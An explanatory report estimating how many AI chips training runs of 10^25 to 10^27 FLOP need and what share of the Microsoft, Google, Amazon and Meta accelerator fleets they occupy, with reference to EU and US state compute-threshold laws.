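# What share of a hyperscaler's AI chips a frontier training run occupies

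## Training runs, accelerator fleets and why their ratio matters

A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. The developer starts with a program that contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The program makes predictions about a batch of text or images, then a procedure measures the error in those predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats with new batches for weeks or months. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition, so researchers measure the size of a run by the total number of these operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of chips and clusters of chips. The largest runs take more than 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

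Developers do this work on accelerators, also called AI chips, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A few hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, own most of the world's supply. The four relevant here are Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, though some lists add Oracle. A company's fleet is all the accelerators it owns, and each of these four fleets contains somewhere from hundreds of thousands to millions of chips.

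The share of a company's chips that a training run occupies affects whether an outsider who sees only the company's totals could tell that the run had happened. A run on 100,000 chips would be impossible to overlook at a company that owned 120,000, but at a company that owned five million, it might change the totals by no more than their usual variation. This matters because governments have begun to attach legal duties to runs above a certain size.

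### Counting a mixed fleet

Fleets contain chips of different makes and ages, and a bare chip count treats a five-year-old processor like a new one. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

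"8-bit" means that the chip uses 8 binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Adding half a million H100s brings the fleet to 2.8 million H100e.

H100e measures the size of a fleet reasonably well but is a poor guide to what a particular part of that fleet can do. It uses peak speed, and a real training run gets only a fraction of the peak, called its utilisation. Where a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI substitutes its 16-bit speed. The unit also ignores memory and the network that links chips together, both of which help determine whether a given group of chips could train a large model at all.

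### Owners and tenants

Most of the best-known AI developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips), and Anthropic's comes mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts rented chips as part of the owner's fleet, so an OpenAI run in a Microsoft data centre occupies part of Microsoft's fleet.

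A large run on Microsoft's or Amazon's chips may therefore be a tenant's or the company's own. Google has many runs of both kinds, since its laboratory Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models on the same fleet that Google rents to customers. Meta has no cloud business, so a run on Meta's chips is almost certainly Meta's. But Meta also rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave, so a Meta model could be trained on another company's fleet. Microsoft takes capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers.

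Hyperscalers also use these fleets for more than training. Epoch AI sorts the uses into three groups: renting to cloud customers, supplying the company's own AI laboratory, and powering products such as search features and ad selection. It calls the ranking of the three "quite unclear to us". Without knowing how much of a fleet normally goes to advertising or to customers, a reader has no baseline for spotting an extra training run.

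### Why 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP

The range comes mostly from law. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article requires the Commission to amend its thresholds as technology changes, but the text as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has the original figure. According to the summary on the Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may argue at the same time that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

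The 10^25 figure covers more than one run. A recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds pre-training (the main run on bulk data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of adjustment) into a single cumulative total. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give two ways to estimate this total, either by tracking how heavily the developer used its chips or by calculating the number of operations from the model's design. An outsider who knows how many chips a run occupied, and for how long, can make a rougher version of the first estimate.

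California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers a "frontier model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers), according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training with the intention of using that much computation, so the definition covers runs still under way. New York's law has the same threshold in nearly the same words (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly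 revenue.

Both states require developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It doesn't have to include the size or location of the training run, which are the details someone counting runs would most want.

The United States came closest to collecting such facts with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports on planned and ongoing training of models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). The department was also to require anyone with a cluster in a single data centre, linked by fast networking and capable in theory of 10^20 operations per second, to report its existence, location and total computing power.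 A cluster exactly at that threshold would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak, though no real run reaches that peak. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His own order of June 2026 sets no FLOP threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models", and developers take part voluntarily.

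The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as part of its test for whether a model is "general-purpose", and advocates of an international treaty on AI have proposed caps well under 10^25 FLOP. On the same chips at the same utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a tenth of the chip-hours of a run of 10^25, so if the larger run occupies a negligible share of a fleet, the smaller one does too.

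### How many models have passed the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, plus 22 that it thought fell short but could not confidently rule out. The count is uncertain because many developers publish nothing about training, and for some of their language models Epoch AI estimated training compute from scores on standard tests. When its researchers tried this on models whose training compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A dozen of the 33 estimates are within that factor of the threshold, at 2.2×10^25 FLOP or below, although several of those are based on disclosed model and data sizes instead of test scores.

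The count of 33 is also more than a year old. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Steady growth from 33 to that range would put the total at very roughly 50 to 75 in October 2026 (arithmetic). This is a guess that combines two studies, which may not count the same things, and both omit unannounced models.

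Few models had reached the upper half of the range by then. Only two models in Epoch AI's list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. The top of the range, 10^27, is about twice the Grok-3 estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection counts a model and its later refinements once, so it is better for identifying large runs than a count of every released version would be.

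### Unnoticed by whom

Whether a training run could go unnoticed depends on who is observing. The engineers who carry it out and the managers who set aside the chips know about it. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, this kind of training takes considerable planning, including "upfront allocation of compute resources". The question is more interesting for people further away, whose records show only totals and not individual jobs.

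Suppose one of the four companies, or a tenant, carries out a run of 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP on that company's chips. The run is noticeable in one of the company's aggregate records, to a reader who hasn't been told about it, if that record differs from the record of an otherwise identical year without the run by more than such records ordinarily vary.

Investors, outside analysts and governments have access to different information. Investors see published accounts and any spending forecasts executives give. Outside analysts can add chip makers' sales figures, press reports and industry estimates, which is roughly how Epoch AI builds its ownership figures. Governments may have legal power to demand internal documents such as capacity plans, which set out how much computing power a company expects to need and who will get it. In Europe, a government may also have received notifications,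 and it can use these documents to check whether the notifications are complete.

The records also fall into three groups: capacity plans, chip orders with the accompanying spending forecasts, and company accounts. Estimating the size of a run from figures like these has some legal precedent. Annex XIII of the AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a model's training compute to be "indicated" by estimates of cost, time and energy consumption. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, considering whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

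### Two ways to state a share

A run's share of a fleet can mean two things, and the two numbers can differ by a factor of five or more.

Take a company with a million identical chips. A run holds 100,000 of them for 73 days, which is a fifth of a year. While it lasts the run has 10% of the fleet, and that is its share at one time. Over the whole year the fleet offers a million chips times 8,760 hours, or 8.76 billion chip-hours. The run uses 175 million of those, so its share of the year's chip-hours is 2%. In general:

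share of the year's chip-hours = share at one time × (days the run lasts ÷ 365)

If the same run uses 50,000 chips for 146 days, its share of the fleet while it runs falls to 5%, but its share of the year's chip-hours stays at 2% because the total work hasn't changed. The same calculation works for a mixed fleet counted in H100e, provided the run gets a similar fraction of peak speed from each kind of chip.

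The 10% figure matters to capacity planners, who have to find 100,000 free chips for the 73 days. Annual accounts add up costs over twelve months, so the 2% figure is closer to what could show up in them.

Real fleets also grow during the year. If the company in the example goes steadily from one million chips in January to two million in December, its average fleet is 1.5 million and the run's share of the year's chip-hours drops to about 1.3%. Growth on that scale is plausible, since the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The biggest runs have also been growing, by 4.6-fold a year on the trend Epoch AI extrapolated in 2025, so a share calculated for one year's run and fleet quickly goes out of date.

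## How many accelerators a run of 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP needs

The number of chips needed for a training run of a given size depends on the length of the run, the speed of the chips and their utilisation. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer.

### From FLOP to chips

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts often assume a utilisation of 30% for a large language model. At that rate one H100 performs about 2.97 × 10^14 operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds, so over a 90-day run each chip performs about 2.3 × 10^21 operations. Dividing 10^25 by that gives about 4,300 chips. As a rule:

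chips = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

The number of accelerators grows in proportion to the size of the run, so a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 43,000 H100s and one of 10^27 FLOP needs about 430,000.

The European Commission gives model providers the same rule rearranged as C = N × L × H × U, where C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the seconds they run, H is their peak speed and U is their utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. An outsider who works back from total compute to the number of chips therefore gets an average. A run that uses 20,000 chips for half its time and 60,000 for the other half gives the same result as one that uses 40,000 throughout.

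The number of chip-hours, which doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, is often more useful than the number of chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9.4 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation.

The legal total can differ from the number of operations the chips perform. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that privately generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on only the best ten counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out tests of the model, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Training a reward model still occupies chips, so a run with a legal total of exactly 10^25 FLOP can occupy more hardware than that figure implies.

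The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting-case values. All the figures are calculated and rounded to two digits.

| Case | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: H100s, 16-bit, 30% utilisation, 90 days | 4,300 | 43,000 | 430,000 |
| Utilisation 15% | 8,700 | 87,000 | 870,000 |
| Utilisation 35% | 3,700 | 37,000 | 370,000 |
| Utilisation 50% | 2,600 | 26,000 | 260,000 |
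| 30 days | 13,000 | 130,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 270 days | 1,400 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| 8-bit training | 2,200 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips, 16-bit | 1,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin chips, 16-bit | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| A fifth of the FLOP in reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation | 6,100 | 61,000 | 610,000 |

### Utilisation

A chip can work on a training run around the clock and still have a utilisation of 30%, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. Utilisation is measured against the chip's peak speed, which doesn't allow for any waiting.

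Published estimates of utilisation differ by more than a factor of three. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other kinds, though they said they were unsure of the best rate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs spread over many chips. The European Commission's worked examples use 50%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35%. They studied two Chinese companies and took the H800 as the standard chip. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links between chips, so it spends more time waiting.

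The chips in the American fleets don't have the H800's limitation, so the 30 to 50% utilisation range probably fits them better. That would make the starting case of 30% slightly pessimistic and its chip counts slightly high. The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute that is accurate to within 30%. Someone who knew the exact number of chips and dates but had to guess the utilisation couldn't guarantee that accuracy, because moving from 30% to 50% raises the estimate by two thirds.

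Reinforcement learning has much lower utilisation than pre-training. The model writes many attempted answers, one small piece of text at a time. For each piece, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again, which leaves their arithmetic units mostly idle. Denain and Wu estimate utilisation in this phase at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix that describes their simulation, so the figure is unsettled.

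A run with both phases has an overall utilisation somewhere between the two:

overall utilisation = 1 ÷ (pre-training's share of the FLOP ÷ its utilisation + reinforcement learning's share ÷ its utilisation)

If reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the FLOP and runs at 10%, while pre-training runs at 30%, the overall figure is 21% and the run needs 1.4 times as many chips. If reinforcement learning accounts for half of the FLOP, the run needs twice as many. If reinforcement learning runs at 1%, the bottom of the appendix's range, a fifth of the FLOP would raise the requirement almost sevenfold. Developers rarely publish how their computation splits between the phases. This increasingly weakens any estimate that starts from FLOP, because a modest number of reinforcement-learning operations can take a very large number of chip-hours.

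### How long a run can last

Stretching a run from 90 days to 270 cuts the number of chips needed by two thirds, so a developer willing to wait could train a large model on a small part of its fleet. But a run can be too long to be worthwhile, because it commits the developer to the methods and chips it had at the start. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

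The figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that training algorithms improve about threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys rises about 1.35-fold. Together these make the same money roughly four times as effective each year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.4 a year. If a developer with a fixed finishing date starts one day later, it loses one day's work but does the rest with methods and chips that are about 0.4% (1.4 ÷ 365) better. The delay increases the total effective computation if the run is longer than 1 ÷ 1.4 of a year, which works out to 8.6 months.

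This assumes that progress is smooth and that the developer can't improve the run while it is going on. Epoch AI leaves the growth of training budgets out of the calculation because it thinks developers can add new chips mid-run with some engineering effort. The limit on run length is economic, not technical, so a developer that cared more about using few chips than about having a competitive model could train for longer.

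Training time for the largest language models released since 2020 has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years. After that, developers would have to scale up runs mostly by using more chips.

For the shortest runs, the number of chips in one place matters more than economics. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs each month, using 16-bit speeds. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP on the entire site would take about six days, and a run of 10^27 about two months. A developer with a site like that has little reason to stretch a 10^25 run over 90 days unless it has other uses for most of the chips.

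### Precision and the H100-equivalent

On the version of the H100 in most large clusters, 8-bit arithmetic runs at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the 16-bit speed, so a run needs half as many chips. Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit speed of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at which a 10^25 run would need about 2,800 H100s instead of 2,200. Only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, was trained in 8 bits, according to its developer. American developers publish much less, so it is hard to know how common the practice is among them.

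The European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision in its database either. An 8-bit run of 10^26 FLOP therefore counts as the same size as a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP, although it occupies half the hardware.

Dividing a run's compute by a fleet's H100e capacity can understate the share of the fleet it needs, because H100e counts use 8-bit speeds and many training runs use 16-bit arithmetic. A fleet of one million H100s has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits but only 10^21 at 16 bits. A 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation over 90 days needs a peak of about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Dividing by the 8-bit speed gives 2.2% of the fleet. The correct share, using the 16-bit speed, is 4.3%, which agrees with the 43,000 chips in the table.

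For a 16-bit run on H100s, each H100e counts as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The same conversion works for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, because their 8-bit speed is also twice their 16-bit speed. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Counting in H100 equivalents (H100e) misstates 16-bit training capacity for chips whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed differs from the H100's. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do about 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so each counts as nearly nine H100e, but at 16 bits they are only about four times as fast as an H100. A 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11,000 Rubin chips, which would count as about 95,000 H100e, while the same run would take 43,000 actual H100s. Older chips with no 8-bit mode, which Epoch AI counts at their 16-bit speed, are undercounted instead. One that matched the H100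 at 16 bits would count as only half an H100e, so a fleet with many such chips could do more 16-bit training than H100s with the same H100e total.

So an estimate of a run's share has to include the assumed precision and, as Rubin chips arrive in quantity, the type of chip the run uses.

Several inputs can also change at once. At 10^26 FLOP, a run of 270 days in 8 bits at 35% utilisation needs about 6,200 H100s, while a run of 30 days in 16 bits at 15% needs about 260,000. Most of this fortyfold difference comes from the length of the run, which doesn't affect chip-hours. The two runs use about 40 million and 190 million chip-hours, a little less than a fivefold difference. A run's share of the year's chip-hours is therefore much easier to estimate than its share of chips at any one time.

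### Checking the rule against real runs

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is the most useful test of the rule because the evidence on its FLOP and the evidence on its chips come from separate sources. Epoch AI estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, without using any information on hardware. Meta's model card gives about 31 million H100-hours on a cluster of roughly 16,000 chips, or about 80 days. For 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 80 days at 30% utilisation, the rule gives 18,500 H100s, which is about 16% too many because actual utilisation was about 35%. That is a good result for such a crude method, though one run from 2024 can't show that it works equally well for newer ones.

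GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a weaker test of the rule. Epoch AI based its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, so any agreement is partly built in. Lee gives the training time as 90 to 100 days, and press reports put the hardware at 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. At the Commission's figure of 3 × 10^14 peak FLOP/s per A100, reaching Epoch AI's estimate would take about 28,000 chips at 30% utilisation, or 25,000 at 34%.

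Elon Musk has said that xAI pre-trained Grok-3, one of the largest known runs, on 100,000 H100s, Tom's Hardware reported. Over 90 days at 30% utilization, those chips would produce 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for the run. To reach that estimate, xAI would have needed about 108 days at 50% utilization, or more chips. It may have used more chips, since it was planning to double the cluster to 200,000 around that time.

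Its successor Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known training run, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts the run at 246 million H100-hours, or about 51 days on 200,000 chips. Together the two estimates imply a utilisation of 57% at 16 bits, which is above all the published ranges and looks especially high if much of the run was reinforcement learning. If xAI trained in 8 bits, the utilisation would be an ordinary 29%. One of the estimates may also be wrong, as Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. Under the starting assumptions, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 470 million H100-hours, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure.

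The table lists the main published estimates beside the number of H100s that the rule gives for a 90-day run at 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision. These H100 counts are not the numbers of chips the developers used.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Main basis of the estimate | H100s by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of hardware and duration | 9,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data | 16,000 |
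| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Scores on standard tests | 28,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | 65,000 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | xAI's statements, hardware and training time | 200,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Scaled up from Grok-3 | 220,000 |

Most of these estimates could be wrong by a wide margin. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and expects the best grade to be within a factor of three of the truth, the middle grade within a factor of ten, and speculative estimates, such as the one for GPT-4, within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Its range for Claude Opus 4 is narrower, with the true figure probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

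### What is known of 2026 models

Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. In July 2026, its list of findings still had the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known run. This is much better evidence of secrecy than evidence that training runs have stopped growing.

Each main GPT release used to take roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP on that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but OpenAI broke the pattern. Outsiders therefore can't infer the size of a run from a new version number, or even from a much better model.

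In an informal estimate, a contributor to an online forum puts the pre-training of a leading 2026 model at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and guesses that the model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The estimate uses no information from the developer. The contributor guesses that a leading company could give 300 megawatts to one pre-training run in late 2025, converts that to 200,000 H100s (or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips), and assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation.

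These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. The same 200,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 30% of their peak 16-bit throughput, would produce about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, no more than the estimate for Grok-3. Someone has probably trained a model above 10^27 FLOP by now, given how much hardware the leading developers have added since Grok 4, but no public source confirms it.

### Power draw and rental value

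An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and losses in the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A 10^25 FLOP run on 4,300 H100s therefore needs about 6 megawatts, a 10^26 run about 60 and a 10^27 run about 600.

Other published factors change this only slightly. For its data on GPU clusters, Epoch AI's *Estimation* page cites a building overhead of 1.14 for AI data centres in 2023, which raises the peak to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used higher overheads but assumed that chips in training draw about three quarters of their peak on average, which gave 1.3 kilowatts per chip and 310 gigawatt-hours over the whole run. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a 10^25 FLOP run uses about 12 gigawatt-hours.

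Newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Dividing the two gives 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, in a fleet that is mostly Blackwell chips. At that rate, a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 48 megawatts instead of 60.

The rental value of a run is its chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for an H100-class chip. At 30% utilisation and 16 bits, a 10^25 run then costs $14 million to $28 million, a 10^26 run $140 million to $280 million, and a 10^27 run $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion. These figures exclude the experiments that come before the final run. Chip-hour prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the whole range rose by that much, a 10^25 run would now cost $18 million to $37 million.

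Epoch AI calculated that Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours cost about $490 million whether the chips were rented or owned. The rental estimate uses prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The ownership estimate adds the run's share of the hardware cost, spread over the chips' working life, to electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity accounts for only $25 million to $62 million (arithmetic), so most of the cost to a hyperscaler that owns its chips is depreciation.

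Epoch AI has also estimated FLOP from training cost when a developer disclosed the cost but not the compute. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that the run used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

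## How large the four fleets are and what share a run takes

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 43,000 H100s for 90 days. Calculating what share of a company's chips that is requires knowing how many it owns, which companies rarely disclose. The best public figures are from Epoch AI, which uses chipmakers' revenue to estimate how many chips each buyer has. Its figures for Google cover all of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

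### From revenue to chips

Most of the world's AI computing power comes from Nvidia chips. Nvidia doesn't consistently report how many of each type it sells, but it reports its data centre revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was for computing hardware. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip types based on executives' remarks about which products are selling, then uses estimated prices to convert the revenue into chip counts. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar, so Epoch AI also interpolates the counts into calendar quarters.

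Dividing a chip's revenue by its average price gives an estimate of how many were sold. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this kind of chip, disclosed $390 million of sales in 2025 of the MI308X, a chip it makes for the Chinese market. At an average price of $12,000, that is about 32,500 chips. Nvidia's revenue is harder to convert because it covers several chip types, and the average prices come from press reports and industry analysts.

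The count of Google's TPUs starts from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's design partner and supplier. Amazon doesn't sell its Trainium chips, so the Trainium count relies on the company's own statements.

### From chips to owners

The next step is to divide Nvidia's chips among its customers. Nvidia said several times in 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

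Bloomberg analysts estimated that, as of January 2025, Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Alphabet for 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Omdia's total is well below Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's sales, so only the proportions are useful, and those are close to Bloomberg's. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres in 2024, so each company's share of data-centre revenue is a little higher, at 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

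These analyst estimates mostly date from 2024 or early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so a large part of each fleet's estimated size is extrapolated. Epoch AI adjusted the 2024 shares to match Nvidia's quarterly statements and the companies' capital expenditure. If Meta had still been buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre output, for example, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital expenditure would have fallen in 2025, which is hard to believe because AI was probably driving the growth in that spending. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share of Nvidia's output to about 13%, kept Microsoft's at 21%, and raised Amazon's and Google's to about 9% each.

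A share of revenue isn't exactly a share of chips, because the largest customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers are a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then relative to their share of revenue they get more chips by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at about half and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Microsoft, which accounts for 21% of the revenue, therefore gets about 22% of the chips.

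There is less evidence on AMD's chips. A single Omdia estimate for 2024 gives Meta about half of the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip that year, and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI considers those shares high and uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta in 2025. Through 2025, Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon owned all the Trainiums, so those shares don't have to be estimated. That changes for TPUs in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom and may get 10% to 20% of the year's production.

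The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a plausible value for each uncertain input, such as the price of a chip or Meta's share of Nvidia's sales, calculates the resulting fleet size, and repeats this many times. The headline figure is the median result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The range reflects only errors the modellers thought of, and it also depends on how the errors relate to each other. For Google, the model draws the numbers of TPUs and Nvidia chips independently. If Google buys more Nvidia chips when it is short of TPUs, the true range is narrower than the published one, and if a mistake shifts both counts in the same direction, it is wider.

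### The four fleets at the end of 2025

Google had the largest fleet, with 4.98 million H100e and a 90% range of 4.25 to 5.85 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About 3.7 million of that came from TPUs and the rest from Nvidia chips. Meta had 2.31 million, with a range of 1.87 to 2.84 million, and about a fifth came from AMD chips. In rounded figures from the same ownership dataset, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, nearly all from Nvidia chips, and Amazon had about 2.5 million from a mix of Nvidia chips and its own.

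The rounded figures seem sound. With Oracle's fleet of just over a million, the five fleets total about 14.3 million H100e, which is 71 or 72% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' share at 71%.

The other check is to rebuild the two fleets from public inputs. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Microsoft's 21% share of that, with the discount adjustment, comes to about 2.9 million, and its share of AMD's chips adds perhaps 0.3 million. That makes 3.1 or 3.2 million, about a tenth below the dataset's figure. Amazon's 9% share of Nvidia's output is about 1.2 million H100e. Amazon said it had also deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and each counts as about two thirds of an H100, so they add 0.9 million. The total of 2.1 million leaves out Amazon's older in-house chips. Both totals are probably too low, because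 13 million is a minimum.

The ranges for Google and Meta extend roughly 15 to 25% either side of the median. The table of shares below assumes the same relative range for Microsoft and Amazon as for Meta, which gives 2.8 to 4.3 million H100e for Microsoft and 2.0 to 3.1 million for Amazon. The assumption is natural for Microsoft, whose fleet, like Meta's, is mostly Nvidia chips with some from AMD. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that Amazon's share of Nvidia sales fell to 5% in 2025. An error of that size applied to everything Nvidia has sold would change Amazon's fleet by about half a million H100e, or a fifth, so the assumed range is about right.

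All these figures are for the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its chart of the hyperscalers' share of the world total because the data wasn't final. The companies have bought many more chips since the end of 2025, so every share calculated from these fleets is probably too high for October 2026.

### What the totals leave out

The totals omit the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI says both programmes produce far fewer chips than Google's and Amazon's. The totals also omit older hardware, because the dataset begins in 2022, or 2023 for TPUs, but that hardware would add little computing power.

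Rented capacity is a bigger gap. Microsoft was almost certainly the source of 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. If it used a similar share of the roughly 780,000 H100e that CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025, it was renting something like 350,000 H100e, a tenth of the number it owned.

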